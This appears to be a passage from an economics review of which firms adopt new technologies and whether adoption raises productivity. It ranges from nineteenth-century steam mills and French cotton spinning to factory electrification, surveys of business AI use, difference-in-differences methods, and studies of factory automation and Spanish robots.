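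Steam mills were larger than water mills but more likely to close. Large mills generally lasted longer. Census records from 1860 include 23 per cent of the largest quarter of mills from 1850 and 17 per cent of the smallest quarter. Yet only 14 per cent of steam mills survived that decade, compared with 21 per cent of water mills. The high fixed costs of steam mills are a likely reason, since owners had to pay an engineer even in bad years.

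The few water mills that switched to steam ended the decade with about twice the revenue of mills of the same age and starting size that kept their wheels. Steam may have caused this growth, or growth may have caused the switch, and censuses taken ten years apart cannot show which came first. Local histories suggest that growth often did. Mills most often switched because they had outgrown their stream or because their owner had lost the rights to the water. J. S. Manning's mill in Columbus, Wisconsin, was already the busiest in the centre of the state, with customers often waiting weeks, and Manning installed steam to keep up with demand. Comparing such a mill with its quieter neighbours would mistake the effect of its popularity for an effect of steam. Mills that switched after a fire or a lawsuit over water would make a better test, but Hornbeck and colleagues found only a handful.

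Hornbeck and colleagues came closer to identifying cause and effect by comparing counties with similar total river flow, ruggedness, transport and access to coal. A river's power depends on its flow multiplied by the height it falls. They calculated this power for each stretch of river, left out rivers too wide to dam, and added up the results for each county. Among similar counties, the remaining differences in water power come from whether a county's water and slopes happen to be in the same place.

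In 1850, counties with one standard deviation less water-power potential had 65 per cent fewer water mills, and the share of their mills using steam was 8.9 percentage points higher. Over the next decade, relative to other counties, their steam share rose by a further 6.8 points, their number of mills by 22 per cent and their milling revenue by 21 per cent. In the later censuses, new mills in counties with poor water power were 17 to 19 points more likely to use steam than new mills elsewhere, while surviving water mills were only 3 to 5 points more likely to have switched. Older mills in those counties also closed at higher rates.

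County water power affected mills in ways other than through their own use of steam, so it is not a valid instrument for the effect of steam on an individual mill. Poor water made a water mill more expensive to build, and new steam mills took customers from nearby water mills. Revenue in counties with poor water also grew about twice as much as the model predicts when each mill benefits only from its own engine. Hornbeck and colleagues attribute the extra growth to local know-how, which made engines more productive as more mills in the county used them. If they are right, the first mill in a county to install steam gained less from it than a similar mill that installed it later.

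Water power persisted despite high turnover among mills. Only 2 per cent of the mills open in 1880 had existed in 1850, but about 70 per cent of the mills that opened in the 1850s still chose water, mostly because they were too small for steam. Those that survived and grew then did not want to abandon their dams, a pattern that Hornbeck and colleagues call recurring lock-in. They estimate that in 1850 a third of the mills that would have chosen steam if starting afresh were locked in to water. In their simulations, steam reaches 30 per cent of mills in 1854 if switching is free and in 1877 if switching is impossible.

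This delay depended on both high fixed costs and the cost of switching. In another simulation with the same switching barriers, a new technology with high fixed costs took 16 years to approach its long-run share, while one with low fixed costs took one year. The less productive mills preferred the technology with low fixed costs, so adopters would be smaller than other firms, rather than larger as usual. Hornbeck and colleagues give cloud computing and large language models as examples of technologies that small firms can use without a large fixed investment.

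Gaps in the records affect these figures somewhat. No returns from Georgia or Louisiana survive from before 1880, and officials used the returns from some counties elsewhere as wrapping paper. A mill that passed to an entirely new owner counts as one closure and one opening, so some of the "new" mills were old ones that already had a wheel. The true difference between new and established mills was therefore probably larger than measured.

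### Mechanised cotton spinning in France

Before mechanization, cotton spinners worked at home, making one thread at a time on a wheel. The new machines spun many threads at once and usually needed water power, so owners had to build mills and bring workers to them. *Technology Adoption and Productivity Growth* (Juhász, Squicciarini and Voigtländer, 2020) compares a French survey of 340 cotton mills in 1806 with an industrial census from around 1840, which covered 528. It also includes figures for ironworks and paper mills, two industries that adopted new machinery in the same period but had worked in purpose-built plants for centuries.

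All the cotton mills in these records were adopters, because the old technology did not use mills. Few had a history of hand spinning. Among 148 owners of early mills, 62.5 per cent were traders, bankers or commercial employees. It therefore makes little sense to ask whether these mills were already productive before they mechanised, but the records do allow a comparison between early and later adopters.

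The early mills differed greatly in productivity. In 1806, a mill at the 90th percentile produced 8.7 times as much per worker as one at the 10th, measured as revenue adjusted for prices. By 1840, the ratio had fallen to 3.2, because output per worker had risen almost fourfold at the 10th percentile but only by about 40 per cent at the 90th. No mills as unproductive as the worst of 1806 remained in 1840.

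| | Cotton spinning | Ironworks | Paper mills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year of first survey | 1806 | 1811 | 1794 |
| Plants in first survey | 340 | 470 | 520 |
| Yearly growth in output per worker to 1840, 10th percentile | 3.9% | 2.2% | 0.7% |
| Yearly growth in output per worker to 1840, 90th percentile | 1.0% | 3.0% | 0.5% |
| Plants that survived to 1840 | 5% | 38% | 12% |

In the other two industries, productivity rose across the whole range, but in cotton the weakest mills mostly closed instead of improving, and new ones replaced them. For example, if five mills produce 40 per worker and five produce 100, replacing the weaker five with new mills that produce 100 raises the industry's average from 70 to 100, although no mill has improved. The cotton mills that survived had already been much more productive in 1806 than those that closed. A historian who judged the pioneers by the oldest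 mills in the 1840 census would therefore wrongly conclude that the pioneers had been excellent firms.

Even among the mills of 1806, later adopters were more productive. Mills younger than the median age of three years produced about 78 per cent more per worker than the rest (a difference of 0.575 in logarithms). Adjusting for the number of workers, the spindles per worker or the type of machine barely changed this gap. Some of the worst older mills had probably closed by 1806, so the first adopters may have started out even further behind than this comparison suggests. By 1840, younger mills no longer had an advantage.

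Juhász and colleagues think that the first owners did not yet know how to organise a mill. Machines had to stand in the right order, shafts had to carry power to every floor, and the building had to withstand constant vibration. The dimensions of 59 mills fit this explanation. Those built before 1820 had anything up to seven floors and ranged from square to ten times as long as they were wide. Later mills mostly had about three floors and were about twice as long as they were wide. Mills close to this later design were more likely to survive.

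Owners could learn such things by looking at a good mill nearby. In 1806, mills farther from one in the top tenth for productivity were much less productive, even within the same French *département*. By 1840, distance mattered far less, presumably because good designs had become common knowledge.

The surveys contain no measure of management, so figures for output per worker do not show whether a mill was badly run or badly designed. Juhász and colleagues used strikes as a rough indicator of management and found them about 30 per cent more frequent in textiles than in the comparison industries. This is weak evidence, because strikes have many causes. There is better evidence against some other explanations. Small workshops and old machines do not fully explain the weak early mills, because the pattern remained after the researchers excluded plants with fewer than ten workers and, in a separate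 test, mills that used the oldest machines. The pattern also appeared in the north and the south of France, although Napoleon's blockade of British trade protected the two regions to different degrees.

The French evidence fits poorly with the idea that the best firms adopt first. Many of the first mills used the technology badly, so an estimate of its benefits based on them would have been far too low for a mill built in 1830. The records leave out people who did not open mills, so they cannot show whether those who did were better or worse at business. A capable merchant might well have waited, watched others make expensive mistakes, and then copied the design that worked.

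### Electricity and the redesign of factories

Electric motors posed a similar layout problem for existing factories, as the economic historian Paul David argued in his 1990 paper *The Dynamo and the Computer*. The paper compared the slow returns from computers with those from electricity. New York and London had generating stations by 1881, but according to History News Network's account of the paper, an observer in 1900 would have found little evidence that electricity was making business more efficient. David wrote that electric motors provided less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and took roughly another two decades to reach half. *Gains from factory electrification* (2025) reports that they provided 80 per cent by 1930.

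A steam-powered factory typically had one large engine, which drove all the machines through shafts and belts. Owners built several floors around the engine and placed machines where the shafts could reach them. Many of the first factories to electrify replaced the engine with a large electric motor and kept most of the shafts, which saved some energy but changed little about how the work was organised. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how manufacturers moved to separate motors for individual machines between 1880 and 1930. They could then do without overhead shafts, build lighter, single-storey factories and arrange machines in the order of the work. Devine considers the energy savings less important than the extra output firms got from the same capital and labour.

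Most of that gain required a new building, and owners had good reason to keep old buildings that were still usable. David concluded that electricity paid off first in industries that were expanding fast enough to build new plants, such as tobacco, metal products, transport equipment and electrical machinery.

The productivity gains from electricity appeared late in national statistics. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, find that American manufacturing productivity began to grow markedly faster after the First World War. They attribute this to factories designed around electricity, which needed less fixed capital and less labour for a given output. In his 1990 paper, David had calculated that the growth of electric motor capacity could account statistically for about half of the acceleration in total factor productivity in the 1920s. This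 calculation cannot separate the effect of the motors from the effects of anything else that was new in the same factories, including their managers.

Researchers cannot repeat the mill study for electricity across the United States, because the census returns of individual factories from this period no longer exist. Factory-level data exist for North Carolina between 1905 and 1926, but most research must use totals for places or industries. In *Powering Up Productivity*, Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues (2020) used figures for each industry in each county from 1890 to 1940. They reasoned that electricity should have mattered most to industries that already used a lot of energy, in places close to early hydroelectric plants. Comparing such cases with others removes fixed differences between industries and between places.

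They found that labour productivity rose quickly where electricity arrived, and that the gains lasted. Capital per worker increased and firms reorganised their work soon afterwards. This contradicts the view that factories needed decades to learn how to use electricity. The slow national gains are easier to reconcile with these findings, because a technology can raise its users' productivity within a few years and still barely affect the national average while few firms use it. David's argument about old buildings could explain why so many factories electrified late, even if it exaggerates how long they then had to wait for results.

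The effects also depended on the size of the existing firms. In counties where firms had been large, productivity rose but employment did not, while in counties where they had been small, both output and employment grew. County totals combine old factories that refitted, new ones that opened and weak ones that closed, so they cannot be used to determine which firms electrified first or whether the small firms themselves grew. Employment in the counties with small firms could have risen because new firms built electric factories there.

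## Surveys of which firms use digital technology and AI

Modern surveys cover more than the old census returns did, including owners' education, a firm's other technology and sometimes its management. Researchers can therefore test more explanations for the productivity gap between firms that use a technology and firms that don't. However, estimates of the share of American firms using AI range from a fifth to more than three-quarters, even among surveys taken in the same months.

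### Why estimates of AI use differ

The US Census Bureau asks businesses about AI every two weeks in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey, and it added a longer set of AI questions in the winter of 2025–26. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) uses the answers to those questions and reports that 18 per cent of firms used AI in at least one business function. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) draws on a survey of senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms, conducted at almost the same time. It reports that 78 per cent of firms used AI in the United States, 71 per cent in the United Kingdom, 65 per cent in Germany and 59 per cent in Australia, or 69 per cent on average.

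The American figure of 18 per cent counts every firm equally, while the 78 per cent figure weights each firm by its number of employees, so it is closer to the share of workers whose employer uses AI. The British and German figures are also weighted by employment, but the Australian one is not. The Census figure comparable to the 78 per cent is the employment-weighted share, which *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* puts at 32 per cent.

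More recent figures show how weighting changes the result. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen 2026) gives the distribution of American firms and workers by firm size. The last column below comes from *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison 2026), in which the software developer Simon Willison averaged the six Census surveys up to 4 October 2026 for each size group. The entry for the smallest firms combines four of his groups.

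| Employees | Share of firms | Share of workers | Firms using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–49 | 95% | 26.6% | about 23% |
| 50–99 | 2.6% | 7.6% | 27.9% |
| 100–249 | 1.5% | 9.7% | 33.5% |
| 250 or more | 0.9% | 56.2% | 40.7% |

The last column averages about 23 per cent when weighted by share of firms and about 34 per cent when weighted by share of workers.

Allen thinks the biggest reason for the disagreement is probably that the surveys sample and count different things. Firms with at least 250 employees supplied 27 per cent of the American executives' responses but only 2 per cent of the Census responses. Weighting by employment should correct for most of that difference, but it raises the Census figure only from 18 to 32 per cent, or 14 of the 60 points between the two surveys. Most of the disagreement must therefore come from something other than firm size.

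The measured rate of AI use depends partly on the wording of the question. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked whether a business had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services". It then changed the last phrase to "in any of its business functions". Allen's figures imply a rate of just under 10 per cent in September 2025, and the first survey with the new wording gave 17 per cent. In manufacturing, the rate rose from about 5 to 12 per cent. Few factories can have taken up AI in those weeks, so most of the increase must have come from uses that the old question left out, such as drafting advertisements.

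Yotzov and colleagues instead gave executives a list that included text generation, visual content, data processing with machine learning, robotics and autonomous vehicles, and asked which the firm currently used. A list can remind people of uses they would not otherwise have thought of as AI. Robots and vehicles do not explain the high total, however, because 54 per cent of American workers were at firms that used language models, according to the same executives. The Census Bureau also got a higher figure when it asked about workers' tasks, with AI in use at firms with 41 per cent of employment, compared with 32 per cent when it asked about business functions. Some employees evidently use AI at firms that do not count themselves as users.

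The two surveys also reach different people. The person who fills in the Census form is typically not an executive, as Yotzov and colleagues point out, and may not know what other departments use. About one respondent in ten answered "do not know" in late 2025, but even if all of those respondents' firms had used AI, the unweighted rate would have been only about 29 per cent. Executives know more about the whole firm, but Allen suggests they may feel pressure to report using AI because it makes the firm look efficient.

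Neither survey can rule out that firms interested in AI were more willing to answer. Only about 10 per cent of the businesses that the Census Bureau approached responded during the winter supplement, some 117,000 in all. The executives belong to standing panels that they agreed to join after a telephone call. In defence of the panels, Yotzov and colleagues show that members' sales and employment move with national statistics. But they first rescaled the American and British panel data to have the same average and spread as those statistics, so the match confirms the timing of booms and slumps but gives little evidence about whether panel members are unusually keen on technology.

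Other estimates vary just as much. Yotzov and colleagues list British surveys that found 9 per cent of firms using AI in 2023, 25 per cent making specific investments in it by 2024, and 49 per cent using it in 2025. The consultancy McKinsey found that nearly nine in ten organisations regularly used AI in 2026, but Benaich (2026) notes in *AI adoption in 2026* that 36 per cent of McKinsey's respondents worked at organisations with more than a billion dollars in revenue. He also cites spending data showing that 56 per cent of one payment firm's business customers paid for AI in September 2026.

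The Census survey remains the best guide to the share of all American firms that use AI, and that share is rising. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) gives a range of 17 to 20 per cent for December 2025 to May 2026. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which reproduces the bureau's series, gives 24.6 per cent for the two weeks to 4 October and 25.0 per cent for the two weeks to 1 November. Between those dates, an executive order led the bureau to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in the question, so the last two figures may not be strictly comparable.

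The choice of definition also affects the measured productivity gap between adopters and other firms. Researchers using a loose definition compare a majority of firms with the minority that don't use AI, while those using a strict one compare a leading minority with all other firms, including those that use AI a little. Two studies could therefore find different gaps in the same economy, even if AI had the same effect on every firm.

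### Size, age and other technology

The best record of American AI use before ChatGPT is the 2018 Annual Business Survey, which covered 850,000 firms. McElheran and colleagues used it in *AI Adoption in America* and found that under 6 per cent of firms used AI, and that these firms employed about 18 per cent of workers. Most very large firms reported at least some use. Among firms of similar size, younger ones were more likely to use AI, which fits the theory that fixed costs favour large firms while old systems hold established ones back.

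Among young firms, AI use was highest where the owners were younger, better educated and more experienced. It was also more common at firms with venture capital, recent innovations and a strategy of rapid growth. Such firms might well have outgrown their rivals without AI, so their later growth would be poor evidence of AI's effects. These patterns suggest that firms already likely to grow were more likely to use AI, but not that they were already more productive, since a young firm that plans to grow quickly may not yet have high output per worker.

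McElheran and colleagues also found that firms using AI tended to use other technologies too, especially cloud computing and robotics, which makes the effect of AI hard to separate from theirs. Controlling for cloud computing helps only if enough firms use one technology without the other. If nearly all AI users also rent cloud services, the few that don't will largely determine the estimate, and they may be unusual in other ways.

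A team led by Daron Acemoglu used the next year's survey to study AI, robotics, dedicated equipment, specialised software and cloud computing. Use of these technologies was associated with about 11 per cent higher labour productivity. The team calculated that this could account for 20 to 30 per cent of the gap in labour productivity between large firms and the median firm in their industry. Even if the technologies caused the whole 11 per cent, most of that gap would have other causes.

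In the Census supplement of 2025–26, firm size mattered less than in 2018. The employment-weighted share of firms using AI was a little under twice the unweighted share, compared with about three times in the earlier survey. The definitions differ, so this is only a rough sign that AI has spread to smaller firms. AI use also no longer rises steadily with firm size. In Willison's averages, firms with one to four employees were slightly more likely to use AI than firms with five to nineteen. Bonney and colleagues describe the pattern as a J, with a small dip before the rise among large firms. A five-person business can now buy a chatbot subscription for each worker, so the fixed costs that explain large firms' early lead may matter less for this kind of AI.

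Some of the remaining size difference may come from how surveys define a user. Suppose every worker has the same 1 per cent chance of using AI, and a firm counts as a user if at least one worker does. A firm with five workers then has a 5 per cent chance of counting as a user, and a firm with 250 workers has a 92 per cent chance, even though their workers are equally likely to use AI. The difference that surveys find between size groups is much smaller, presumably because the person answering for a large firm does not know about, or does not count, every worker who uses AI.

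A firm's industry matters at least as much as its size. According to Allen, about 33 per cent of firms in professional services and 30 per cent in finance used AI at the end of 2025, compared with roughly 12 per cent in manufacturing. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports rates of 50 to 60 per cent among very large firms in information, professional services and finance. Output per worker is high in finance for reasons that have little to do with AI, so a study that pools all industries would find AI users more productive even if users and non-users within each industry were equally productive. Most researchers therefore compare firms within an industry.

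Bonney and colleagues found that 57 per cent of firms that use AI did so in three or fewer business functions. The most common were sales and marketing, at 52 per cent of users, strategy and business development, at 45 per cent, and IT, at 41 per cent. Production, distribution and sourcing were the least common. A manufacturer that counts as an AI user may therefore have no AI on its factory floor that could raise output per worker there.

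The number of ways a firm uses AI is more informative about the firm than whether it uses AI at all. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, firms that used AI in more functions and for more tasks reported better commercial performance. This is the firm's own view of how its business is doing, not a measure of productivity. A firm that is doing well may have money and attention to spare for experiments, so the finding does not show that using AI more widely would improve a struggling business.

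### How well productivity predicts AI use in Britain

Britain has the most detailed survey evidence on productivity and AI use because Yotzov and colleagues matched executives' answers to company accounts. They measured labour productivity as real value added per employee, taken from each firm's latest accounts, and estimated how the probability of using AI varied with productivity and other characteristics. Their sample contained 2,793 firms, 63.6 per cent of which used AI.

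On its own, an increase of one log point in labour productivity went with a 6.31 percentage point higher probability of using AI. One log point means that productivity is about 2.7 times as high, which is an awkward unit. A doubling is ln 2 = 0.693 log points, so it corresponds to

6.31 × 0.693 = 4.4 percentage points

When all the other characteristics, industry and survey date are held constant, the coefficient falls to 3.16, so a doubling of productivity corresponds to a difference of 3.16 × 0.693 = 2.2 percentage points in the share of firms using AI. For example, if 64 per cent of firms at one level of productivity use AI, about 66 per cent of otherwise similar firms with twice the productivity do.

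The next table gives the same kind of conversion for the other characteristics. Each entry is the percentage-point difference in the probability of using AI.

| Difference between two firms | On its own | With controls |
|---|---|---|
| Twice the labour productivity | +4.4 | +2.2 |
| Twice the employees | +2.2 | +3.5 |
| Twice the average wage | +8.8 | +4.5 |
| Firm ten years older | −1.1 | +1.5 |
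| Directors ten years older on average | −5.3 | −6.0 |
| Productivity growth in 2025 ten points higher | +2.2 | +2.4 |

The estimate for productivity with controls is imprecise. Its standard error is 1.82, so the 95 per cent confidence interval for a doubling of productivity runs from about −0.3 to 4.7 points. The data are therefore compatible with no link between productivity and AI use among otherwise similar firms, and also with a link as strong as the one estimated without controls. There is clearer evidence that more productive firms use a larger number of AI technologies. With controls, a doubling of productivity is associated with about 0.1 more technologies, compared with an average of 1.4, and the difference is statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

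It is also unclear whether researchers should control for wages. Firms with skilled staff pay more, and skill could lead to both high productivity and AI use. In that case, controlling for wages removes a misleading part of the link between productivity and AI use. But productive firms can also afford to pay more for the same staff, and then the control removes some of the productivity difference that the researchers want to study. The estimates with and without controls are useful as a range, and neither is obviously right.

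The age of a firm's directors predicts AI use better than the age of the firm. Older firms were less likely to use AI overall, partly because they tend to have older directors, but among firms with the same size, pay and directors' age, the older ones were slightly more likely to use it. In the American survey of 2018, by contrast, younger firms were more likely to use AI after adjusting for size. The results may differ because the British sample covers only firms with ten or more employees, which leaves out most start-ups. Cheap chatbots may also have been easier for old firms to adopt than the machine-learning systems of 2018.

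These estimates start from productivity and predict AI use. One can roughly turn them round to find how much more productive AI users were:

gap ≈ slope × variance of log productivity / (share using AI × share not using AI)

The standard error and the number of firms in the simple comparison imply that log output per worker has a variance of about 0.7. The gap is then 0.0631 × 0.7 / (0.636 × 0.364) = 0.19 log points, so AI users produced about 20 per cent more per worker than other firms. The slope is small despite this gap because productivity varies so much within both groups.

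The same survey suggests that AI had caused little of this gap. When Yotzov and colleagues asked executives how AI had affected sales per employee over the past three years, 89 per cent said it had made no difference. The average reported effect in Britain was 0.29 per cent. If all of it occurred at the 71 per cent of firms that used AI, it averaged about 0.4 per cent at those firms, while the gap was about 20 per cent. If AI caused the whole gap, executives must have underestimated its effect about fiftyfold.

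Executives may well have underestimated AI's effect on productivity somewhat. They could choose only from broad categories, and a manager who sees a gain of half a per cent is likely to answer "no impact". The question covered three years, so it missed earlier gains from machine learning or robots. Benefits may also arrive late, as in the J-curve. But a delayed benefit cannot explain a gap that already exists, and the executives expected AI to raise productivity by only 1.9 per cent over the next three years.

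The link with recent productivity growth is harder to interpret. A firm whose productivity grew ten percentage points faster in 2025 was 2.4 percentage points more likely to use AI, holding constant its level of productivity and the other characteristics. Firms with faster productivity growth could have been more likely to adopt AI, but most users probably had AI during at least part of 2025, so it could also have already raised their productivity. Yotzov and colleagues calculate productivity growth as sales growth minus employment growth, and neither clearly predicted AI use when they entered the two separately.

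With controls, executives at larger and better-paying firms expected bigger productivity gains from AI over the next three years, while higher current productivity went with slightly smaller expected gains, if anything. If firms with more to gain are more likely to adopt AI, these answers suggest that size is a better guide than productivity to which firms those are. Productive firms might adopt AI because they keep up with new technology in general, even if they have no more to gain from it than other firms.

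### Skills and digital infrastructure

In an earlier study from 2023, Flavio Calvino and Luca Fontanelli of the OECD compared AI users in eleven countries. Official business surveys are confidential, so they wrote a program to analyse each country's survey in the same way. Their data mostly predate generative AI. They found that AI use was most common in information technology and professional services, and among large firms and, to some extent, young ones. AI users also tended to be more productive than other firms, especially the largest users.

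Much of this productivity advantage was associated with other assets. AI users were more likely to employ IT specialists, have fast broadband and use other digital technology, and their advantage shrank when Calvino and Fontanelli compared firms with similar assets. A firm with good data, fast connections and programmers was likely to be productive already and also found AI easier to adopt.

In related work on French firms, the same two economists distinguished between companies that bought AI from outside suppliers and those that developed their own. Buyers were more productive than non-users, but apparently because productive, highly digital firms chose to buy AI. For developers, the link between AI and higher productivity remained after the economists adjusted for selection. Developers may have gained more because building AI requires more co-invention than buying it, which fits the technology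 to the firm's own operations. They may also have had unusually able engineers, whose skill the surveys do not fully measure.

Controlling for skills and infrastructure can correct too little, but it can also correct too much by removing part of the gain from adopting AI. Suppose a firm hires five data specialists because it has decided to use AI, and they raise its output by 5 per cent. Comparing it with a firm that already employs five such specialists but doesn't use AI would hide that gain, even though the first firm would not have made it without adopting AI. It makes sense to control for specialists employed before the decision but not for those hired because of it, and a survey that records only current staff can't separate the two groups.

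### Management as a common cause

Good management could produce the same pattern, even in firms without skilled programmers. Britain's Office for National Statistics found in its 2023 survey that firms with better management practices were more likely to have adopted AI, and McElheran and colleagues found the same for American factories.

For management to be a common cause, it must also raise productivity by itself. In a survey of about 35,000 American manufacturing plants, Nicholas Bloom, Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that differences in management practices accounted for more than a fifth of the variation in productivity, at least as much as research spending, computers or workers' education did. That study shows a correlation, but a trial in Indian textile firms gives better evidence of cause and effect. Bloom and other colleagues gave randomly chosen plants free management consulting,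 and productivity there rose by 17 per cent in the first year. The consultants changed how the plants handled quality, stock and machine maintenance, so the gain did not depend on a new general-purpose technology.

An invented example shows how large a productivity gap between AI users and non-users can arise from management alone. Half of the firms in an industry have good managers and produce 120 per worker, while the other half have poor managers and produce 100. AI has no effect on output, but 80 per cent of the well-managed firms use it and only 40 per cent of the others do. Two-thirds of AI users are then well managed, so users average 113.3 per worker. Only a quarter of non-users are well managed, so they average 105. In a survey, AI users would appear 8 per cent more productive.

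Comparing firms with equally good managers would remove this gap, but no survey measures management perfectly. If the survey misclassifies the management of one firm in five, AI users still lead by 6.3 among firms rated as well managed and by 5.1 among firms rated as badly managed. Controlling for the rating therefore removes only about a third of the false gap. A productivity lead that remains after a long list of controls may still come from something that was measured badly.

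Management can also make a technology more useful. Bloom, Raffaella Sadun and John Van Reenen found that American multinationals in Europe got more productivity from computers than other multinationals did, mainly because of how they hired, promoted and rewarded people. Businesses also got more from their computers after American companies took them over. If AI works the same way, well-managed firms would adopt it earlier and gain more from it, and a badly managed firm that copied their software could benefit much less.

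### What a single survey date leaves open

None of these controls shows whether firms using AI were already more productive before they adopted it, and a larger sample from the same date would not show this either.

The British data offer a partial clue because company accounts appear months after the year they cover. If a firm began using AI in late 2025, its latest accounts probably describe its productivity before adoption. But the survey asked which technologies a firm currently used, so its results don't distinguish a firm that began in 2019 from one that began the month before the survey. Yotzov and colleagues plan to repeat their questions in all four countries twice a year from 2026. If enough of the same firms keep answering, researchers will be able to see which non-users take up AI and check how productive they were beforehand.

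## Studies that follow the same firms before and after adoption

Records that follow the same firms for several years can show how firms performed before they adopted a technology, which a survey from a single date cannot. In the main studies that use such records, the firms that adopted factory automation, robots or AI were already larger, more productive or faster-growing. Researchers also use these records to estimate the effects of adoption, but the estimates differ widely, partly because they depend on which firms the adopters are compared with.

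### Difference-in-differences

The standard method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change at other firms from the change at adopters:

effect = (adopters after − adopters before) − (others after − others before)

If adopters gain 8 and other firms gain 2, for example, the estimate is 6. Any lasting difference between the groups cancels out. A plant with an excellent manager might always produce 20 more per worker than its neighbours, but that 20 is there both before and after adoption, so subtracting one figure from the other removes it. Researchers don't have to measure how good the manager is, as they would with a single survey.

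With many firms and years, the same idea becomes a regression:

y_it = α_i + γ_t + β · D_it + ε_it

Here y_it is the performance of firm i in year t, α_i is the firm's lasting level of performance, and γ_t is whatever affects all firms in that year. D_it is 0 before the firm adopts and 1 afterwards, β is the estimated effect of adoption, and ε_it is everything else.

The estimate is correct only if adopters would have changed by as much as the comparison firms did had they not adopted. Economists call this the parallel-trends assumption. It allows adopters to have been more productive from the start, but not to have been on course to grow faster anyway. Whether it holds also depends on the unit of measurement. Suppose a technology does nothing and both groups grow by 10 per cent, adopters from 122 to 134.2 and comparison firms from 98 to 107.8. Adopters gain 2.4 more, so researchers would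 find an effect if they measured in dollars but not if they used logarithms. Most studies of firms use logarithms, because a large and a small firm are more likely to grow by the same percentage than by the same amount.

Nobody can test the assumption directly, since it concerns what adopters would have done without the technology. But researchers can check whether the two groups moved together before adoption. They estimate how the gap between the groups in each earlier month or year differs from the gap in the last one before adoption, and look for estimates that are clearly different from zero. Passing this pre-trend check makes the assumption more believable, but in a small sample even a large divergence can go undetected because the estimates are too imprecise.

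### Automation in American factories

In 1988 and 1993, the US Census Bureau asked manufacturers whether they used any of 17 computer-based technologies, including robots, computer-aided design, numerically controlled machine tools and factory networks. The surveys covered plants with more than 20 employees in five industries, including metal products and instruments. In *The Effect of Technology Use on Productivity Growth*, McGuckin, Streitwieser and Doms (1996) linked the answers to census figures on value added per worker. In the 1993 survey, plants with 13 or more of the technologies produced about 26 per cent more per worker than plants with none, after adjusting for size, age, capital per worker, workforce, region and detailed industry.

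McGuckin and colleagues had data for both dates on 1,708 plants, which were larger and used more technology than most. The table shows value added per worker, in thousands of 1987 dollars, for plants that stayed in the same band of technology use and those that moved up one.

| Technologies used in 1988 | Stayed in the band | Growth | Moved up one band | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.6 → 52.8 | 21% | 42.2 → 49.8 | 18% |
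| 1–2 | 50.2 → 54.9 | 9% | 53.3 → 62.3 | 17% |
| 3–5 | 60.4 → 66.2 | 10% | 64.3 → 69.5 | 8% |
| 6–12 | 72.2 → 80.0 | 11% | 75.6 → 87.9 | 16% |

Among plants that already had some of the technologies, those about to add more were already 5 to 6 per cent more productive than those that did not add any. Their later productivity growth showed no clear pattern, as it was faster in two rows of the table and slower in the other two. Across the whole panel, productivity rose by 11.2 per cent at plants that increased their use of the technologies, 11.4 per cent at plants that did not change it and 13.6 per cent at plants that reduced it.

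The regressions gave a similar result. At a single date, each extra technology was associated with about 1.5 per cent higher productivity. When McGuckin and colleagues related changes in productivity to changes in the number of technologies, each added technology was associated with a productivity increase of only 0.2 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval about −0.6 to 1.0 per cent). *The Effect Of Technology Use On Productivity Growth* concludes that the gap at a single date arises mainly because good performers are more likely to use advanced technology.

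The evidence that adopters were already ahead is stronger than the evidence that adoption did little. Between the two surveys, the average plant reported about four changes, counting both additions and removals, but a net gain of only half a technology. Some plants probably tried machines and gave them up, but some answers must have been wrong. If errors made up half of the variation in reported changes, the estimated effect would be about half its true size. Doubling the top of the confidence interval to correct for this gives 2 per cent, more than the 1.5 per cent found at a single date. The productivity figures also come from 1987 and 1992, a year before each survey, so a machine installed in early 1993 counts as adopted but could not have affected the 1992 output figure.

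Mark Doms, Timothy Dunne and Kenneth Troske (1997) found much the same for pay and skills. Plants with many of these technologies paid higher wages and employed more educated workers, managers and skilled craft workers. But plants that adopted more technology did not upgrade their workforces noticeably faster than others, because they already employed skilled, well-paid people before adopting it.

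Canadian adopters seem to have done better. According to the Chicago Fed (1996), Statistics Canada researchers followed plants over time and found that users of advanced manufacturing technology gained market share and labour productivity relative to non-users. The technology could have caused those gains, or the users may already have been pulling ahead before they adopted it.

### Matching on past performance

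When adopters and other firms followed different trends before adoption, researchers often look for non-adopters whose history resembles that of the adopters. They usually start by estimating each firm's propensity score, which is the probability that a firm with its characteristics adopts. They can then pair each adopter with a non-adopter that has a similar score, or keep all the firms and use the scores to weight them.

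Matching adopters to non-adopters on a single year's productivity can create an effect where none exists. Suppose an adopter's output per worker is usually 120 and a non-adopter's is usually 90, but in the matching year the adopter does badly and the non-adopter does well, so both are at 100. The next year they return to 120 and 90, so the technology appears to have added 30 even though it had no effect.

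Temporary swings of this kind were large in the American factories. Plants that began in the most productive fifth of their industry lost about 60 per cent in productivity relative to those that began in the least productive fifth, holding technology use and other factors constant. Among plants that started in the same fifth, those with 13 or more technologies then had about 22 per cent more productivity growth than those with none. The technology may have taken time to raise productivity, or the plants using it may have been good plants that had a poor year in 1987. Matching on several years of performance reduces this problem, because bad luck rarely lasts that long.

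### Robots in Spain

Koch, Manuylov and Smolka (2020), in *Robots and Firms*, used a survey of about 1,900 Spanish manufacturers each year from 1990 to 2016. They studied 4,446 firms that had no robots when they entered the survey, 644 of which later adopted them. They also made a simple comparison of only about 100 firms, all of which survived for the whole period. Those that adopted robots between 1990 and 1998 increased their employment by more than 50 per cent between 1998 and 2016, while those that never adopted cut theirs by more than 20 per cent.

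Firms that later adopted robots were already larger and had higher labour productivity when they entered the survey. A firm whose output was one standard deviation higher was 7 percentage points more likely to adopt, a large difference given that only about 15 per cent of the firms ever did. Among firms with the same output, however, labour productivity did not clearly predict adoption. Productive firms may therefore have adopted robots mainly because they were large, as in the fixed-cost models.

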